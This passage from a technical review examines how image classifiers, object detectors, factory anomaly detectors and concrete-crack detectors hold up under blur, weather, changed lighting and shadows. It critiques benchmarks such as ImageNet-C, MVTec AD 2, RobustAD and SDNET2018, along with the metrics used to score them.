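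On the undegraded images, the rule caught both errors, but it sent 237 of the 270 images to a person. Picking 237 images at random would have caught both errors about 77% of the time. Both errors were also among the 14 images with a confidence below 0.60, which is better evidence because it would be very unlikely by chance. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught them with only 14 reviews, but it was chosen after seeing the results and would need a fresh test. The system was correct on all 33 images that the rule did not send to a person, but with so few images, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on them extends down to 89.43%.

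Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya report the rule's results only for undegraded images, where there were two errors to catch. At the middle intensity there were 166, and the rule would catch them only if the network's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar images. If the confidence does fall, nearly every image goes to a person, who has to judge the same blurred and noisy picture. A proper test would report, for each intensity, how many images go to review and how many of the rest are misclassified.

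Cleaning up images before classifying them can increase errors. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard noise-removal program on the images before passing them to ResNet-50, the network's mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the program also removed fine detail, even from images without noise. Evening out the local contrast instead, with some retraining, lowered the mCE to 74.5%.

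### The strength at which a detector first fails

Testing at a few fixed severities can show that a classifier works at one level and fails at the next, but not where between them it starts to fail. To find that point, Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, took 100 photographs, mostly from dashcams, and used software to add fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, extra brightness or darkness in steps of 2.5%, from zero to full strength. For each photograph, they recorded the first strength at which the detector named a different object or its bounding box moved too far. The detector's score for each condition is the average of these strengths over all photographs.

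Averaged over the seven conditions, the detector Faster R-CNN first failed at 71.9% of full strength. Two detectors from the YOLO family, which developers favour for their speed, first failed at 43.0% and 43.5%, and Detectron2 at 39.6%. The two YOLO models were much more sensitive to shadow than to fog, first failing at about 20% on average for shadow and about 60% for fog.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest reading such averages as operating limits, though they note that the failure points varied widely between photographs and that a limit may need to account for this. Faster R-CNN's average for fog is 70%, so they would consider it dangerous to rely on the detector in anything thicker. But an average is the wrong statistic for a safety limit. If the detector first fails at 40% on half the photographs and at 100% on the other half, the average is also 70%, and a vehicle driven up to that limit would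 already have failed in half of the scenes. The limit should be the strength at which the detector fails on the first few photographs, although 100 photographs would give only a rough estimate of it.

The method also compares each answer with the detector's own answer on the unaltered photograph, not with the true contents of the scene. A detector that misses a pedestrian in both clear weather and fog would therefore lose no points. For inspection, a tester would have to restrict the search to cracked blades that the classifier catches under nominal conditions and report the others separately as misses.

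Another problem is the strength scale. With snow, the detectors' confidence dropped sharply at the first step and then recovered as the snow got heavier, so the software's 10% is clearly not a light version of its 50%. With darkness, all four detectors lasted until at least 88.5% on average, so Pettersen and Zhu conclude that the detectors can work at night. That seems too optimistic, because a photograph darkened by software lacks the noise of a real night image. They accept that the strengths need matching to physical measurements, such as visibility for fog and millimetres per hour for rain. This would be fairly easy on a factory bench, since a light meter can measure how much light each lamp setting delivers.

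A second experiment tested detectors that a student racing team had trained to find traffic cones. Extra training on software-generated weather raised the average score over the seven conditions from 83.9% to 89.6%. The score for sun flare rose from 65% to 92.5%, but every retrained detector scored below the original in snow.

### Do gains on software corruptions carry over to photographs?

Researchers disagree about whether a model that does better on corrupted images will also do better in real conditions. In the largest test of this question, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models' results on altered images with their results on unaltered photographs from other sources, including a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

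More accurate models tend to do better on any test set, so Taori and colleagues corrected for this. They estimated how well ordinary models with a given accuracy on the standard test do on the new photographs, then measured how far each model exceeded that estimate. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the new photographs, a model that scores 80% and 70% has an "effective robustness" of 2 percentage points.

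On this measure, robustness to software corruptions predicted very little of the robustness on the newly collected test set. The correlation was 0.24, so the first accounts for roughly 6% of the variation in the second. Only training on much more data helped across several of the new test sets, and the gains were small and inconsistent.

That is strong evidence against treating a corruption score as a general measure of robustness, but weaker evidence about glare or dirt, because none of the new test sets isolates such a condition. Taori and colleagues also found that some single corruptions, such as brightness and blur, predicted results on new photographs better than others did, and they said they did not want their results to discourage research on corruptions.

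Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer an explanation. Many methods for improving ImageNet-C scores rely on augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. Developers leave out the 15 test corruptions, as the rules require, but they may still use similar-looking alterations that prepare the model for the test. For example, laying several shifted copies of an image over each other produces something much like motion blur.

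To check this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from ten corruptions that look as different as possible from those in ImageNet-C but are equally hard for an ordinary model. Every augmentation method they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet-C.

| Training method | Average error on ImageNet-C | Average error on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
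| AugMix (mixtures of several simple alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise added in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian keeps almost none. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains also carry over to real conditions that look like the training corruption, but probably not to others. They did not test this on real photographs, and their measure of similarity worked poorly for brightness, one of the conditions that matter most in inspection.

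More recent evidence looks better for software at first. Agnihotri and colleagues tested models that label every pixel of a road scene, first on images with the 15 corruptions and then on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation between the two average scores was 0.759. For individual conditions it varied widely:

| Software corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
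|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted results in real fog better than artificial fog did. The low figure for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption lightens images. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, but it repeats the analysis in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support.

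The figures of 0.24 and 0.759 are compatible because they measure different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores without removing the effect of general accuracy. Better models tend to score higher on both kinds of image, which is enough to produce a correlation. That correlation may be sufficient for choosing the best of several models, but it does not show that special training against corruptions will help in real fog, which Taori and colleagues doubt. Neither correlation gives an error rate. If every model lost 10 points in artificial fog and 40 in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, but the software test would still greatly underestimate the loss in real fog.

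### What software corruptions are good for

The usual reply to these doubts is that corrupting images with software is quick, gives the same result every time, and allows graded levels of severity. With 299 photographs of different cracked blades, a script can produce four conditions at five severities, or 5,980 images, in a few hours. Photographing the same set would take weeks, and the dust would settle on the window differently each time. Repeatability is especially useful after a software update, when the engineers want to know whether the new version does worse than the old one on the same images.

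However, the copies add no new cracks. Similarly, *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector of machine parts on 2,156 images, but these consisted of only 196 photographs and ten corrupted copies of each.

A failure on corrupted images is easier to act on than a success. If a classifier starts missing cracks when software dims the image slightly, an engineer can turn down the real lamp and see within an hour whether the same thing happens. If the classifier passes, the corruption may have been too mild or too unlike the real condition. To check, the tester can photograph a few sound and cracked blades at several measured lamp settings and look for the corruption severity that shifts the classifier's scores as much as dimming the lamp does. If no severity does, the corruption is not a usable substitute for dimming the lamp, and the tester has to use photographs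 taken under the real lamp.

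## Factory inspection under changed lighting: MVTec AD 2 and RobustAD

Photographs taken under physically changed lighting are slow to collect, but two public datasets now provide them for factory inspection. MVTec AD 2, from the German machine-vision software company MVTec, and RobustAD, from researchers at Amazon, both appeared in 2025 and test anomaly detectors on photographs of products.

MVTec AD 2 succeeds MVTec AD, for years the standard benchmark in this field. The older dataset has more than 5,000 images in fifteen categories, and the best detectors now get nearly all of it right. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading methods often score within one percentage point of each other on such benchmarks, too close to tell a better method from a lucky training run. *ISP-AD*, which introduces a dataset of screen-printing defects, notes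 that most public datasets favour optimal imaging conditions, so good results on them overstate how well a detector would work in a factory.

### The same scenes under different light

MVTec AD 2 has more than 8,000 images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. According to MVTec, the training and validation images show only sound products, so a detector never sees a defect before the test. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions plastic fragments in the rice that fill less than 0.1% of the image. It also lists at least four lighting conditions for every product: regular, underexposed, overexposed, and lit by additional sources.

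MVTec AD 2 has three sets of test images. The public set covers all the lighting conditions, and anyone can download its correct answers. According to MVTec, the private set shows products in regular light, and the mixed set shows the same scenes in varied light. MVTec keeps the answers for these two sets on a server, which scores the results researchers submit.

Because both splits show the same scenes, a detector's lower score on the mixed split can't be due to harder defects, such as fainter scratches, which is the main doubt about comparisons of this kind. However, the mixed split also includes some images in the training light, so the drop between the two splits understates the loss in unfamiliar light. If a quarter of the images had the training light, the loss on the rest would be roughly a third larger than the overall drop. Because the answers are hidden, researchers can see which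 of a detector's decisions changed with the light but not which of them were right.

### How a memory bank turns a change of light into an alarm

Several of the best detectors on this dataset use a memory bank, like the turbine-blade detector described earlier. SuperADD, which Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) entered in a competition on MVTec AD 2, works as follows.

1. The program cuts each photograph of a sound product into overlapping windows and passes them to DINOv3, a network with about 840 million parameters that its developers trained on a huge collection of general images. SuperADD uses the network as it is, without further training.
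2. For each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, DINOv3 produces a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch looks like. The program takes one vector from each of four layers of the network. Early layers respond mostly to edges and texture, later ones more to what the object is.
3. The program stores the vectors in a memory bank for each layer and discards near-duplicates. To find these, it counts how many of a vector's 100 nearest neighbours are unusually close, and keeps the vectors with the lowest counts.
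4. For each patch of a new image, it finds the most similar stored vector in each layer and averages the four distances.
5. It flags every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold, then closes small gaps and fills holes in the flagged areas.

The score of a patch p is therefore

s(p) = ¼ Σₗ min d(fₗ(p), m),

where fₗ(p) is the patch's vector in layer l, d is the distance between two vectors, and the minimum is over all vectors m in that layer's memory bank.

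Roming and colleagues set the threshold using only images of defect-free products. They keep an eighth of the training images out of the memory bank, score them, and find the value that 95% of the scores stay below. They then multiply this value by 1.3 to 1.5. Without this scaling, the detector would flag 5% of the area of the held-out products.

Changed light gives the same patch different pixels and therefore a different vector. Take a single layer with invented numbers. Suppose that the 95% value is 0.16 and the factor 1.5, so the threshold is 0.24, and that a sound patch lies 0.15 from the nearest stored vector. A new lamp then moves the patch's vector by 0.20. If this movement is at right angles to the original difference, the new distance from the same stored vector is

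√(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25,

and the sound patch raises a false alarm, unless another stored vector happens to be closer. The same movement can also hide a defect. A scratched patch at 0.30 could end up as close as 0.10 if dim light makes the scratch look like plain metal. The threshold stays at 0.24 throughout, because it was set from products in the old light.

### What the hidden test images revealed

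The usual score on the private splits is pixel-level F1. Precision is now the share of flagged pixels that lie on a defect, and recall is the share of defect pixels that the detector flags. The table gives the average F1 over the eight products, in per cent.

| Detector | Same light as in training | Mixed light | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
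| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| SuperAD | 47.8 | 43.2 | 10% |
| ISVL | 53.81 | 51.43 | 4% |
| SuperADD | 57.42 | 54.35 | 5% |

PatchCore is an older memory-bank detector. EfficientAD, designed to process an image within milliseconds, trains one small network to imitate another on defect-free products and treats disagreement between the two as a sign of a defect. MSFlow estimates how likely an image's features are for a defect-free product. SuperADD has the highest score in both kinds of light, though ISVL's score drops slightly less when the light changes. PatchCore's score drops little only because it was already very low.

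PatchCore's low F1 score is partly a threshold problem. AU-PRO doesn't depend on a single threshold. It measures the share of each defect's area that the detector flags, averaged over all defects and over a range of thresholds that flag no more than a set share of defect-free pixels, usually 5% on this dataset. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) lists published AU-PRO scores of 41.9% for PatchCore and 40.0% for EfficientAD in regular light. PatchCore is slightly ahead on this measure, but its F1 is less than a quarter of EfficientAD's. The two measures also weight large and small defects differently, so the threshold may not explain all of the gap.

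Zhang and colleagues chose SuperAD's thresholds by maximising F1 on the public test images, which include defects and every lighting condition. A factory starting a new product has no such images. SuperADD did better without using any defects to set its threshold, so its result is more relevant to practice.

The averages hide large differences between products:

| Product | EfficientAD, same / mixed light | SuperAD, same / mixed light | SuperADD, same / mixed light |
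|---|---|---|---|
| Cans | 0.8 / 0.1 | 17.3 / 1.9 | 11.59 / 0.38 |
| Fabric | 7.6 / 1.0 | 77.4 / 65.3 | 88.47 / 86.14 |
| Fruit jelly | 20.8 / 18.2 | 41.3 / 40.9 | 68.03 / 67.75 |
| Rice | 15.0 / 0.5 | 60.9 / 61.2 | 73.83 / 74.32 |
| Sheet metal | 9.3 / 3.8 | 59.5 / 59.7 | 55.74 / 55.47 |
| Vials | 30.5 / 26.5 | 42.8 / 40.8 | 64.37 / 63.52 |
| Wall plugs | 4.4 / 0.3 | 13.7 / 6.7 | 26.43 / 18.38 |
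| Walnuts | 34.6 / 13.3 | 69.1 / 69.1 | 70.88 / 68.84 |

EfficientAD loses almost its entire score on rice, while SuperADD does slightly better on rice in mixed light. Roming and colleagues put SuperADD's average drop at about 2 percentage points, but their table gives 3.07. Cans and wall plugs account for nearly 80% of that drop, and the other six products lose less than one point on average. So a plant that makes fabric, unlike one that makes cans, could conclude that SuperADD copes well with changed light.

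An F1 of 0.38% for cans means that the lower of precision and recall is between 0.19% and 0.38%. Either the detector misses nearly every defective pixel or nearly every pixel it flags is a false alarm, and F1 alone doesn't distinguish the two. An engineer would lower the threshold in the first case and raise it in the second. Zhang and colleagues saw SuperAD flag bright reflections on cans and vials, which points to false alarms. But Roming and colleagues describe many of the can defects in the public images as barely visible to the human eye, and SuperADD scored 0.00% on those, so misses are at least as plausible.

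SuperAD, ISVL and SuperADD were entries in VAND, a workshop challenge at a large computer-vision conference. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2025 edition, which devoted one of its two tracks to real distribution shifts. Many successful entries that year used a different design or different settings for each product, but the 2026 rules require the same design and settings for all eight products. Roming and colleagues compare SuperADD with the four best entries of 2025, so their comparison does not show how it ranks among the 2026 entries.

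### Separating the effect of light from the difficulty of the product

Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained INP-Former, one of the best detectors on the older MVTec AD. Instead of using a memory bank, it summarises each test image in six typical patterns, called prototypes, and tries to rebuild the image's features from them. Whatever it can't rebuild counts as anomalous. This might help with changed lighting, since the prototypes come from an image in the same light as the possible defect.

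INP-Former reached an image-level AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD but only 63.4% on the public images of MVTec AD 2. Most of this drop comes from the new products and their defects rather than the changed lighting, since the detector's average AUROC on MVTec AD 2 is only 68.2% in regular light alone.

Liang and Osorio Rivera also compared each lighting condition with regular light. Some conditions are identified only by a number, and the same name can mean different changes for different products.

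| Condition | Products | Change in image AUROC (points) | Change in AU-PRO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | 8 | +1.11 | +0.49 |
| Underexposed | 8 | −4.04 | −4.70 |
| Shift 1 | 8 | −1.72 | −9.26 |
| Shift 2 | 7 | −0.15 | −3.40 |
| Shift 3 | 7 | −2.53 | −5.90 |

Each AUROC is calculated within one kind of light, so these seemingly modest losses don't measure how well a fixed threshold would separate sound from defective products across all kinds of light.

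The fruit jelly results show how much this matters. Each of the four lighting conditions has 5 sound and 15 defective images, which gives 4 × 75 = 300 pairs of a sound and a defective image in the same light. INP-Former ranks 226 of these correctly (75%). Pooling all the lights gives 20 × 60 = 1,200 pairs, of which it ranks 732 correctly (61%). The other 900 pairs compare images in different light, and it ranks only 732 − 226 = 506 of them correctly (56%), which is little better than guessing. Fixed thresholds fail because changing the light moves this detector's scores by about as much as a defect does.

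The condition averages also hide failures on individual objects. On walnuts, INP-Former's AUROC stays at 94.7% in overexposed and underexposed images but falls to 56.7% in shift 1. On vials, it falls from 82.7% to 52.0% with underexposure. The AUROC of a single-prototype version rises from 88.0% to 94.7% under the same change, so the defects are evidently still detectable in the dark images.

Liang and Osorio Rivera warn that these individual figures are noisy, because each combination of product and light has only 4 to 12 sound images and they trained each version once. With 4 sound images of sheet metal, moving a single one from the lowest score to the highest changes the AUROC by 25 points. The collapse on walnuts is harder to attribute to noise, because nearly four of the 10 sound images would have to move that far to produce it, and the single-prototype version shows almost the same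 fall. The samples are far too small to estimate a false-alarm rate. By the zero-failure test, no false alarms on 4 independent sound products would only rule out a rate above 53%, and on 12 a rate above 22%.

### RobustAD changes the light, the pose and the background separately

In MVTec AD 2, only the lighting changes. In a factory, parts can also arrive at a slightly different angle or on a different tray. For *Robust AD*, Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) therefore collected images with separate, controlled changes in several factors. The *RobustAD Dataset* page on Hugging Face lists three kinds of object: circuit boards with scratches, melted solder or missing components; reflective metal car parts with dents, chips or small holes; and piles of packets from pharmaceutical packaging, where the defect may be a wrong number of packets.

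Each object has one set of images taken in the original conditions and further sets that each introduce one kind of change. For the circuit boards, the lighting set contains photographs taken in the morning, afternoon and evening, and for the shadow set the photographers moved the lamp. Most of the changed sets have 60 to 120 images of sound objects and 40 to 90 of defective ones, many more than the cells of MVTec AD 2 have. The table gives PatchCore's image AUROC in per cent.

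| Condition | Circuit boards | Metal parts | Piles of packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 96.3 | 87.9 | above 99.9 |
| Lighting | 73.9 | 96.6 | 95.9 |
| Shadows | 46.7 | not tested | 84.3 |
| Position | 67.2 | 89.5 | 61.7 (with rotation) |
| Rotation | 68.5 | 88.3 | see position |
| Scale | not tested | 80.9 | 75.3 |
| Background | not tested | 74.9 and 83.5 | 51.2 |

The most harmful change depends on the product. On the packets, PatchCore made almost no errors in the original conditions but did no better than guessing with a new background, which included a new box colour. Changed lighting had little effect on the packet results, but it lowered the circuit board score by more than 22 points, and shadows lowered it by almost 50. A plant that tested only for lighting would have approved the packet detector without discovering that it fails when the background changes.

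For metal parts, the detector did better in changed light than in the original light. The new lighting may have made dents easier to see, or the parts in that set may have had more obvious defects. We can't tell which from RobustAD because it lacks images of the same metal parts in every condition. MVTec AD 2's paired splits do show the same objects under different lighting.

Some AUROCs on the circuit boards are stranger. PaDiM, another detector that compares patches with sound examples, fell from almost 100% in the original conditions to 10.4% in changed light. In about nine pairs out of ten, it rated the sound board as more anomalous than the defective one. If the light had only hidden the defects, the AUROC would be near 50%. One possible explanation is that the photographers took more of the sound boards at times of day when the light was most unusual. The score would then depend on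 the time of day as much as on the defects. Whatever the cause, the result can't be used to estimate a miss rate, and anyone who collects test images should photograph sound and defective parts in equal shares at each time of day.

RobustAD's summary measure is the average relative drop, which compares performance under the changes with performance in the original conditions. For PatchCore, the drop is 28.7 points of AUROC on circuit boards, 26.3 on packets and 4.1 on metal parts. These figures match an average that counts any improvement as zero, so a gain under one change can't offset a loss under another. But the measure still averages over changes, and at a plant with a fixed camera and a window, changes in light will matter far more than changes in scale.

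Pemula and colleagues built RobustAD because they thought software-made test images often fail to capture real variation. They compared it with a corrupted copy of MVTec AD of the kind used in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023), which changes brightness or contrast or adds blur or noise, each at severity 3. The corruptions lowered PatchCore's average precision, another measure of ranking, by 0.9 points. The real changes lowered it by 26.9 points on circuit boards and 34.8 on packets, but only 3.4 on metal parts.

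But simulated distortions can also be harsher than real changes. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) applied noise, blur, colour changes, artificial shadows and other distortions to three sets of inspection images. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%. On real photographs of turbine blades with changed lighting, background or camera angle, it fell only from 71.9% to 70.3%. The products differ in both comparisons, so neither shows how simulated and real changes compare on the same part. Together, though, they show that a corruption's severity level is a poor guide to how much performance will drop in a factory.

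### Brightness copies, stronger features and fixed lamps

The cheapest remedy is to show the detector more kinds of light before use. When SuperADD fills its memory bank, it multiplies the pixel values of the sound images by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Roming and colleagues intend this to imitate different exposure times, but they apply the factor after subtracting the average colour of a standard image collection, which changes its effect. Suppose that black is 0, white is 1 and the average is 0.45. A pixel at 0.25 with a factor of 1.2 becomes

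0.45 + 1.2 × (0.25 − 0.45) = 0.21,

so it gets darker, whereas a 20% longer exposure would brighten it to 0.30. The alteration is really a change of contrast. It may still help, but Roming and colleagues don't report scores with and without it. Neither version moves a reflection across a can.

Brightness copies can also cause missed defects, because the more normal appearances the memory bank contains, the more likely a faint defect is to resemble one of them. Anyone who adds these copies should therefore check the miss rate as well as the false-alarm rate.

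Stronger pretrained features probably account for more of the recent progress. PatchCore and SuperAD both compare patches with a memory bank, but SuperAD takes its features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and its F1 is more than ten times as high. The two also set thresholds and prepare images differently, so the features don't explain the whole difference. DINOv2 features also don't guarantee a high score, since INP-Former uses them too. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that a detector's choice of layers matters as well. They link PatchCore's relatively good results under artificial changes to its skipping the earliest of the network's main stages, and note that this also makes it worse at finding small defects.

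The third remedy is to keep the lighting constant. The *Datasheet VIADUCT*, which documents another inspection dataset, describes a dome with five cameras and nine LED panels. If the dome is closed and the lamps are stable, afternoon sun and reflections from a passer-by's white shirt no longer affect the images. For cans and other reflective products, on which even SuperADD fails in mixed light, this is the only remedy of the three with a good chance of working. It doesn't stop lamps from ageing or dust from collecting. The VIADUCT images contain background dust, and these specks were deliberately not labelled as defects.

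Baitieva and colleagues also observe that most anomaly detectors could be used to detect a drift in conditions, because they react to it so strongly. If the scores of nearly all parts rise within an hour, a failing lamp is a more likely cause than a sudden wave of defects. This provides a simple degradation detector, but only for changes that raise the scores, so it would miss lighting that makes defective parts look normal.

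### The missed parts that pixel scores leave out

Pixel-level F1 doesn't measure how many defective parts get through, which a plant needs to know. Suppose ten parts have one defect each. One defect covers 10,000 pixels, and the detector finds 9,000 of them. The other nine cover 50 pixels each, and the detector misses them completely. Recall is 9,000 / 10,450 ≈ 86%, and with a precision of 90% the F1 is 88%, far above any average in the tables here, but nine of the ten defective parts pass as sound. A detector that marks a third of every defect and nothing else misses no defective parts, but its F1 is only 50%.

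Pixel-level F1 counts pixels, so a defect with 200 times the area has 200 times the weight, although Zhang and colleagues defend the metric as giving equal weight to all anomalous regions regardless of size. AU-PRO weights each defect equally, but it averages over thresholds, and a plant has to pick one.

Liang and Osorio Rivera show that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many small defects. On the older MVTec AD, where INP-Former's AUROC is 99.7%, they set a threshold at the mean score of the defect-free images plus two standard deviations. Of the 250 images with the smallest defects, 36% scored below it. Pooling fifteen categories with different score levels may explain some of these misses, but small defects are clearly the most likely to be missed.

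SuperADD also often overlooks missing pieces, such as broken-off parts of wall plugs, and even empty vials. Every patch of an empty vial may resemble glass or background already in the memory bank, so no single patch looks wrong. Baitieva and colleagues explain that a detector can only find such defects by recognizing that something normal is absent, which requires knowledge of the whole object. Readers can't tell from SuperADD's F1 of 64% for vials that it often misses empty ones. Drug manufacturers instead test vial inspection by counting rejected vials.

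SuperAD's F1 score for whole images is hard to interpret. It rises from 70.2% in regular light to 74.4% in mixed light, while the pixel-level score falls. On the public split, defective images outnumber sound ones by almost two to one, so a detector that flagged every image would reach an average F1 of about 79%. If the private splits have a similar mixture, the rise could come from SuperAD flagging more images under changed light rather than from better detection.

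Baitieva and colleagues use a more practical measure, the share of good parts that a detector passes when its threshold lets through 2% of the bad ones. On a difficult set of real production images, PatchCore has an AUROC of 88.0% but passes only 16.5% of the good parts at that threshold, so people would have to inspect the other 83.5%. Setting the threshold requires labelled defects. Baitieva and colleagues don't report this measure for their tests with changed conditions.

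With the public images of MVTec AD 2, a researcher could set the threshold on defect-free products in regular light, keep it fixed, and count how many defective parts the detector misses in each kind of light. There are only 15 defective images for each product in each light, so a detector that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of up to 18%.

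## Shadows: crack inspection and the search for the worst case

A factory can keep the light on its parts constant by putting a dome over them, but inspectors who photograph bridges and roads for cracks have to work among the shadows of railings, trees and passing lorries. Cracks appear in photographs as thin dark lines, so a shadow can hide a crack or be mistaken for one. Stains and damp patches cause similar problems.

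### Darkness, difference and ratio

Suppose that sound concrete has a grey level of 180 and a crack 120, and that a shadow then halves the light.

| | Full light | Half shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Sound surface | 180 | 90 |
| Crack | 120 | 60 |
| Difference | 60 | 30 |
| Crack divided by surface | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A rule that flags everything darker than 150 works in full light, but in the shadow it also flags the sound surface, producing one large false alarm that hides the crack. A rule that looks for a drop of at least 40 levels ignores the shadowed surface but misses the crack there, which is only 30 levels darker than its surroundings. The ratio of the crack's brightness to that of its surroundings is the same in both columns, so a rule that flags anything below 80% of the surrounding brightness finds the crack in both.

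Even the ratio rule fails at the edge of the shadow, where the brightness drops from 180 to 90. That ratio is 0.5, so the edge stands out more than the crack. A program could reject the edge by requiring equally bright concrete on both sides of a dark line, but the shadow of a cable also meets that requirement, leaving only the line's shape to tell it from a crack. The ratio is also only roughly constant in practice. A crack is a groove that looks dark partly because direct sun doesn't reach into it, and the softer light inside a shadow can change its contrast. In a shadow that leaves 5% of the light, the concrete and the crack have grey levels of 9 and 6, and sensor noise can easily hide the difference.

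A learned model may not learn to use the ratio of a crack's brightness to that of the surrounding concrete. Neural networks add up weighted pixel values, which makes differences easy to compute. Many also divide by the typical spread of values, which brings them closer to a ratio, but a single divisor can't suit an image that is half in shadow. The training images matter at least as much. If they are all evenly lit, darkness, difference and ratio separate cracks from concrete equally well, so nothing in training favours the ratio. Brightening or darkening whole training images makes the model rely less on absolute darkness, but it doesn't add shadow edges to those images.

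### SDNET2018 has shadows but no shadow labels

Dorafshan, Thomas and Maguire (2018) published *SDNET2018*, which became a standard dataset for concrete cracks. They took 230 photographs of bridge decks, walls and pavements at Utah State University and cut them into 56,092 square pieces, each showing about 6 × 6 centimetres of concrete. Of these, 8,484 contain cracks, which are between 0.06 and 25 millimetres wide. One pixel covers about a quarter of a millimetre, so the narrowest cracks are a quarter of a pixel wide and can appear at most as a faint darkening.

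The images deliberately include shadows, stains, holes, rough finishes and debris, but the folders sort the pieces only by type of surface and by whether they are cracked. Nobody can calculate a miss rate for shadow from the dataset without first tagging the shadowed pieces. Dorafshan and colleagues report a single accuracy for each surface, using AlexNet. The table gives the accuracy from the better of their two training methods. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that never flags anything, assuming the test images have the same share of cracks as the whole dataset.

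| Surface | Pieces with a crack | AlexNet's accuracy | Accuracy without flagging anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge decks | 14.9% | 91.92% | 85.1% |
| Walls | 21.2% | 89.31% | 78.8% |
| Pavements | 10.7% | 95.52% | 89.3% |

AlexNet misjudged about 8% of the image pieces from bridge decks. That error rate is compatible with missing anywhere from none of the cracks, if every error was a false alarm, to 54% of them, if every error was a missed crack.

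Even with shadow labels, the dataset would be small for a stress test. Its 56,092 images are pieces of 230 photographs, and pieces of the same photograph aren't independent, so 230 is the better measure of its size. That is fewer than the 299 cracks needed to show a miss rate below 1%, and most of the photographs don't show a crack in shadow. The light also varied little. Dorafshan and colleagues measured 1,500 to 3,000 lux on the surface, while direct sun can reach tens of thousands. *Assessment of Cracking Development in Concrete Precast Crane Beams* makes the broader criticism that most of the images come from controlled conditions and may not represent what inspectors meet on site.

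Researchers still use SDNET2018, though not all with the same care. *TinyML pipeline for efficient crack classification in UAV-based structural health inspections*, a study of classifiers small enough for drones, splits the data by original photograph so that neighbouring pieces don't end up in both the training and test sets. *Automatic bridge crack detections* uses only the 2,025 cracked pieces of bridge deck, with the cracks outlined by hand. The outlines make it possible to measure more finely how well a model traces a crack, but the study has no uncracked pieces on which to count false alarms.

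### Stains, damp and other false cracks

Several road datasets include things that are easily mistaken for cracks. *RHA-Net* (2022) introduced CamCrack789, which has 789 pavement images with water stains, oil stains, leaves, soil and shadows, some blurred by the movement of the robot that took them. The UDTIRI-Crack dataset in *Vehicular Road Crack Detection with Deep Learning* (2025) adds moss and zebra-crossing stripes. Such images are useful for training, but a single score over all of them could hide a failure on damp patches.

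Other work studies the lookalikes themselves. *Data-Driven Pseudo-Crack Cognition and Removal for Intelligent Pavement Inspection* (2025) uses the term "pseudo-cracks" for the crack-like edges of water stains, fallen leaves and ruts, and presents a dataset for learning to recognise them. *CERBERUS* (2025) shows why this is needed. The benchmark has a simple scene, in which the camera flies along a straight path, and a harder one, set in an underpass with varied lighting and surfaces at many angles. In the harder scene, the detector missed some of the cracks and often flagged shadows and the ordinary seams between building elements. It also labelled graffiti as a crack with high certainty, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person would not have caught that error.

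Water darkens concrete much as a shadow does, and the edge of a damp patch can look like a crack. But water also stays in a crack after the surface around it has dried, which can make the crack easier to see. A single photograph of wet concrete could therefore be easier or harder to classify than a dry one, so a test needs cracked and sound concrete at several stages of drying. On roads, standing water also causes glare, which researchers have studied less than shadow.

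Shadows can also distort measurements of cracks that the model does find. *Robust Perspective Correction for Real-World Crack Evolution Tracking* (2025) compared two photographs of one crack, one in even daylight and one with a moving shadow. The crack measured 36% larger in area and 14% longer in the shadowed photograph. An engineer tracking the crack would conclude it was growing. However, the photographs were also taken from different angles, so the shadow may not account for the whole difference.

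### Painting shadows onto photographs

*Generative adversarial network based on domain adaptation for crack segmentation* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) estimates that most public datasets contain only a few dozen shadowed cracks, whereas training a good model generally takes 800 to 1,000.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Pavement Cracks Coupled With Shadows*, built a dataset of pavement cracks in images with shadows. The images vary in how much of the frame the shadow and the pavement take up, and they include both single linear cracks and cracks that branch into a network. Their method removes the shadow, then detects the crack. They also train on images with altered brightness to prepare the model for changes of season and weather. They report better results than earlier methods on both existing datasets and their own.

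A year later, in *Crack segmentation using discrete cosine transform in shadow environments*, Zhang and Liu (2024) produced a much larger set by adding shadows in software. They took 4,776 crack images from public datasets and covered each with a partly transparent layer of random ellipses, rectangles and polygons to imitate the shadows of road signs, buildings and branches. They then blurred the edges of the shapes. Because the cracks hadn't moved, Zhang and Liu could reuse the existing outlines and draw only the missing ones.

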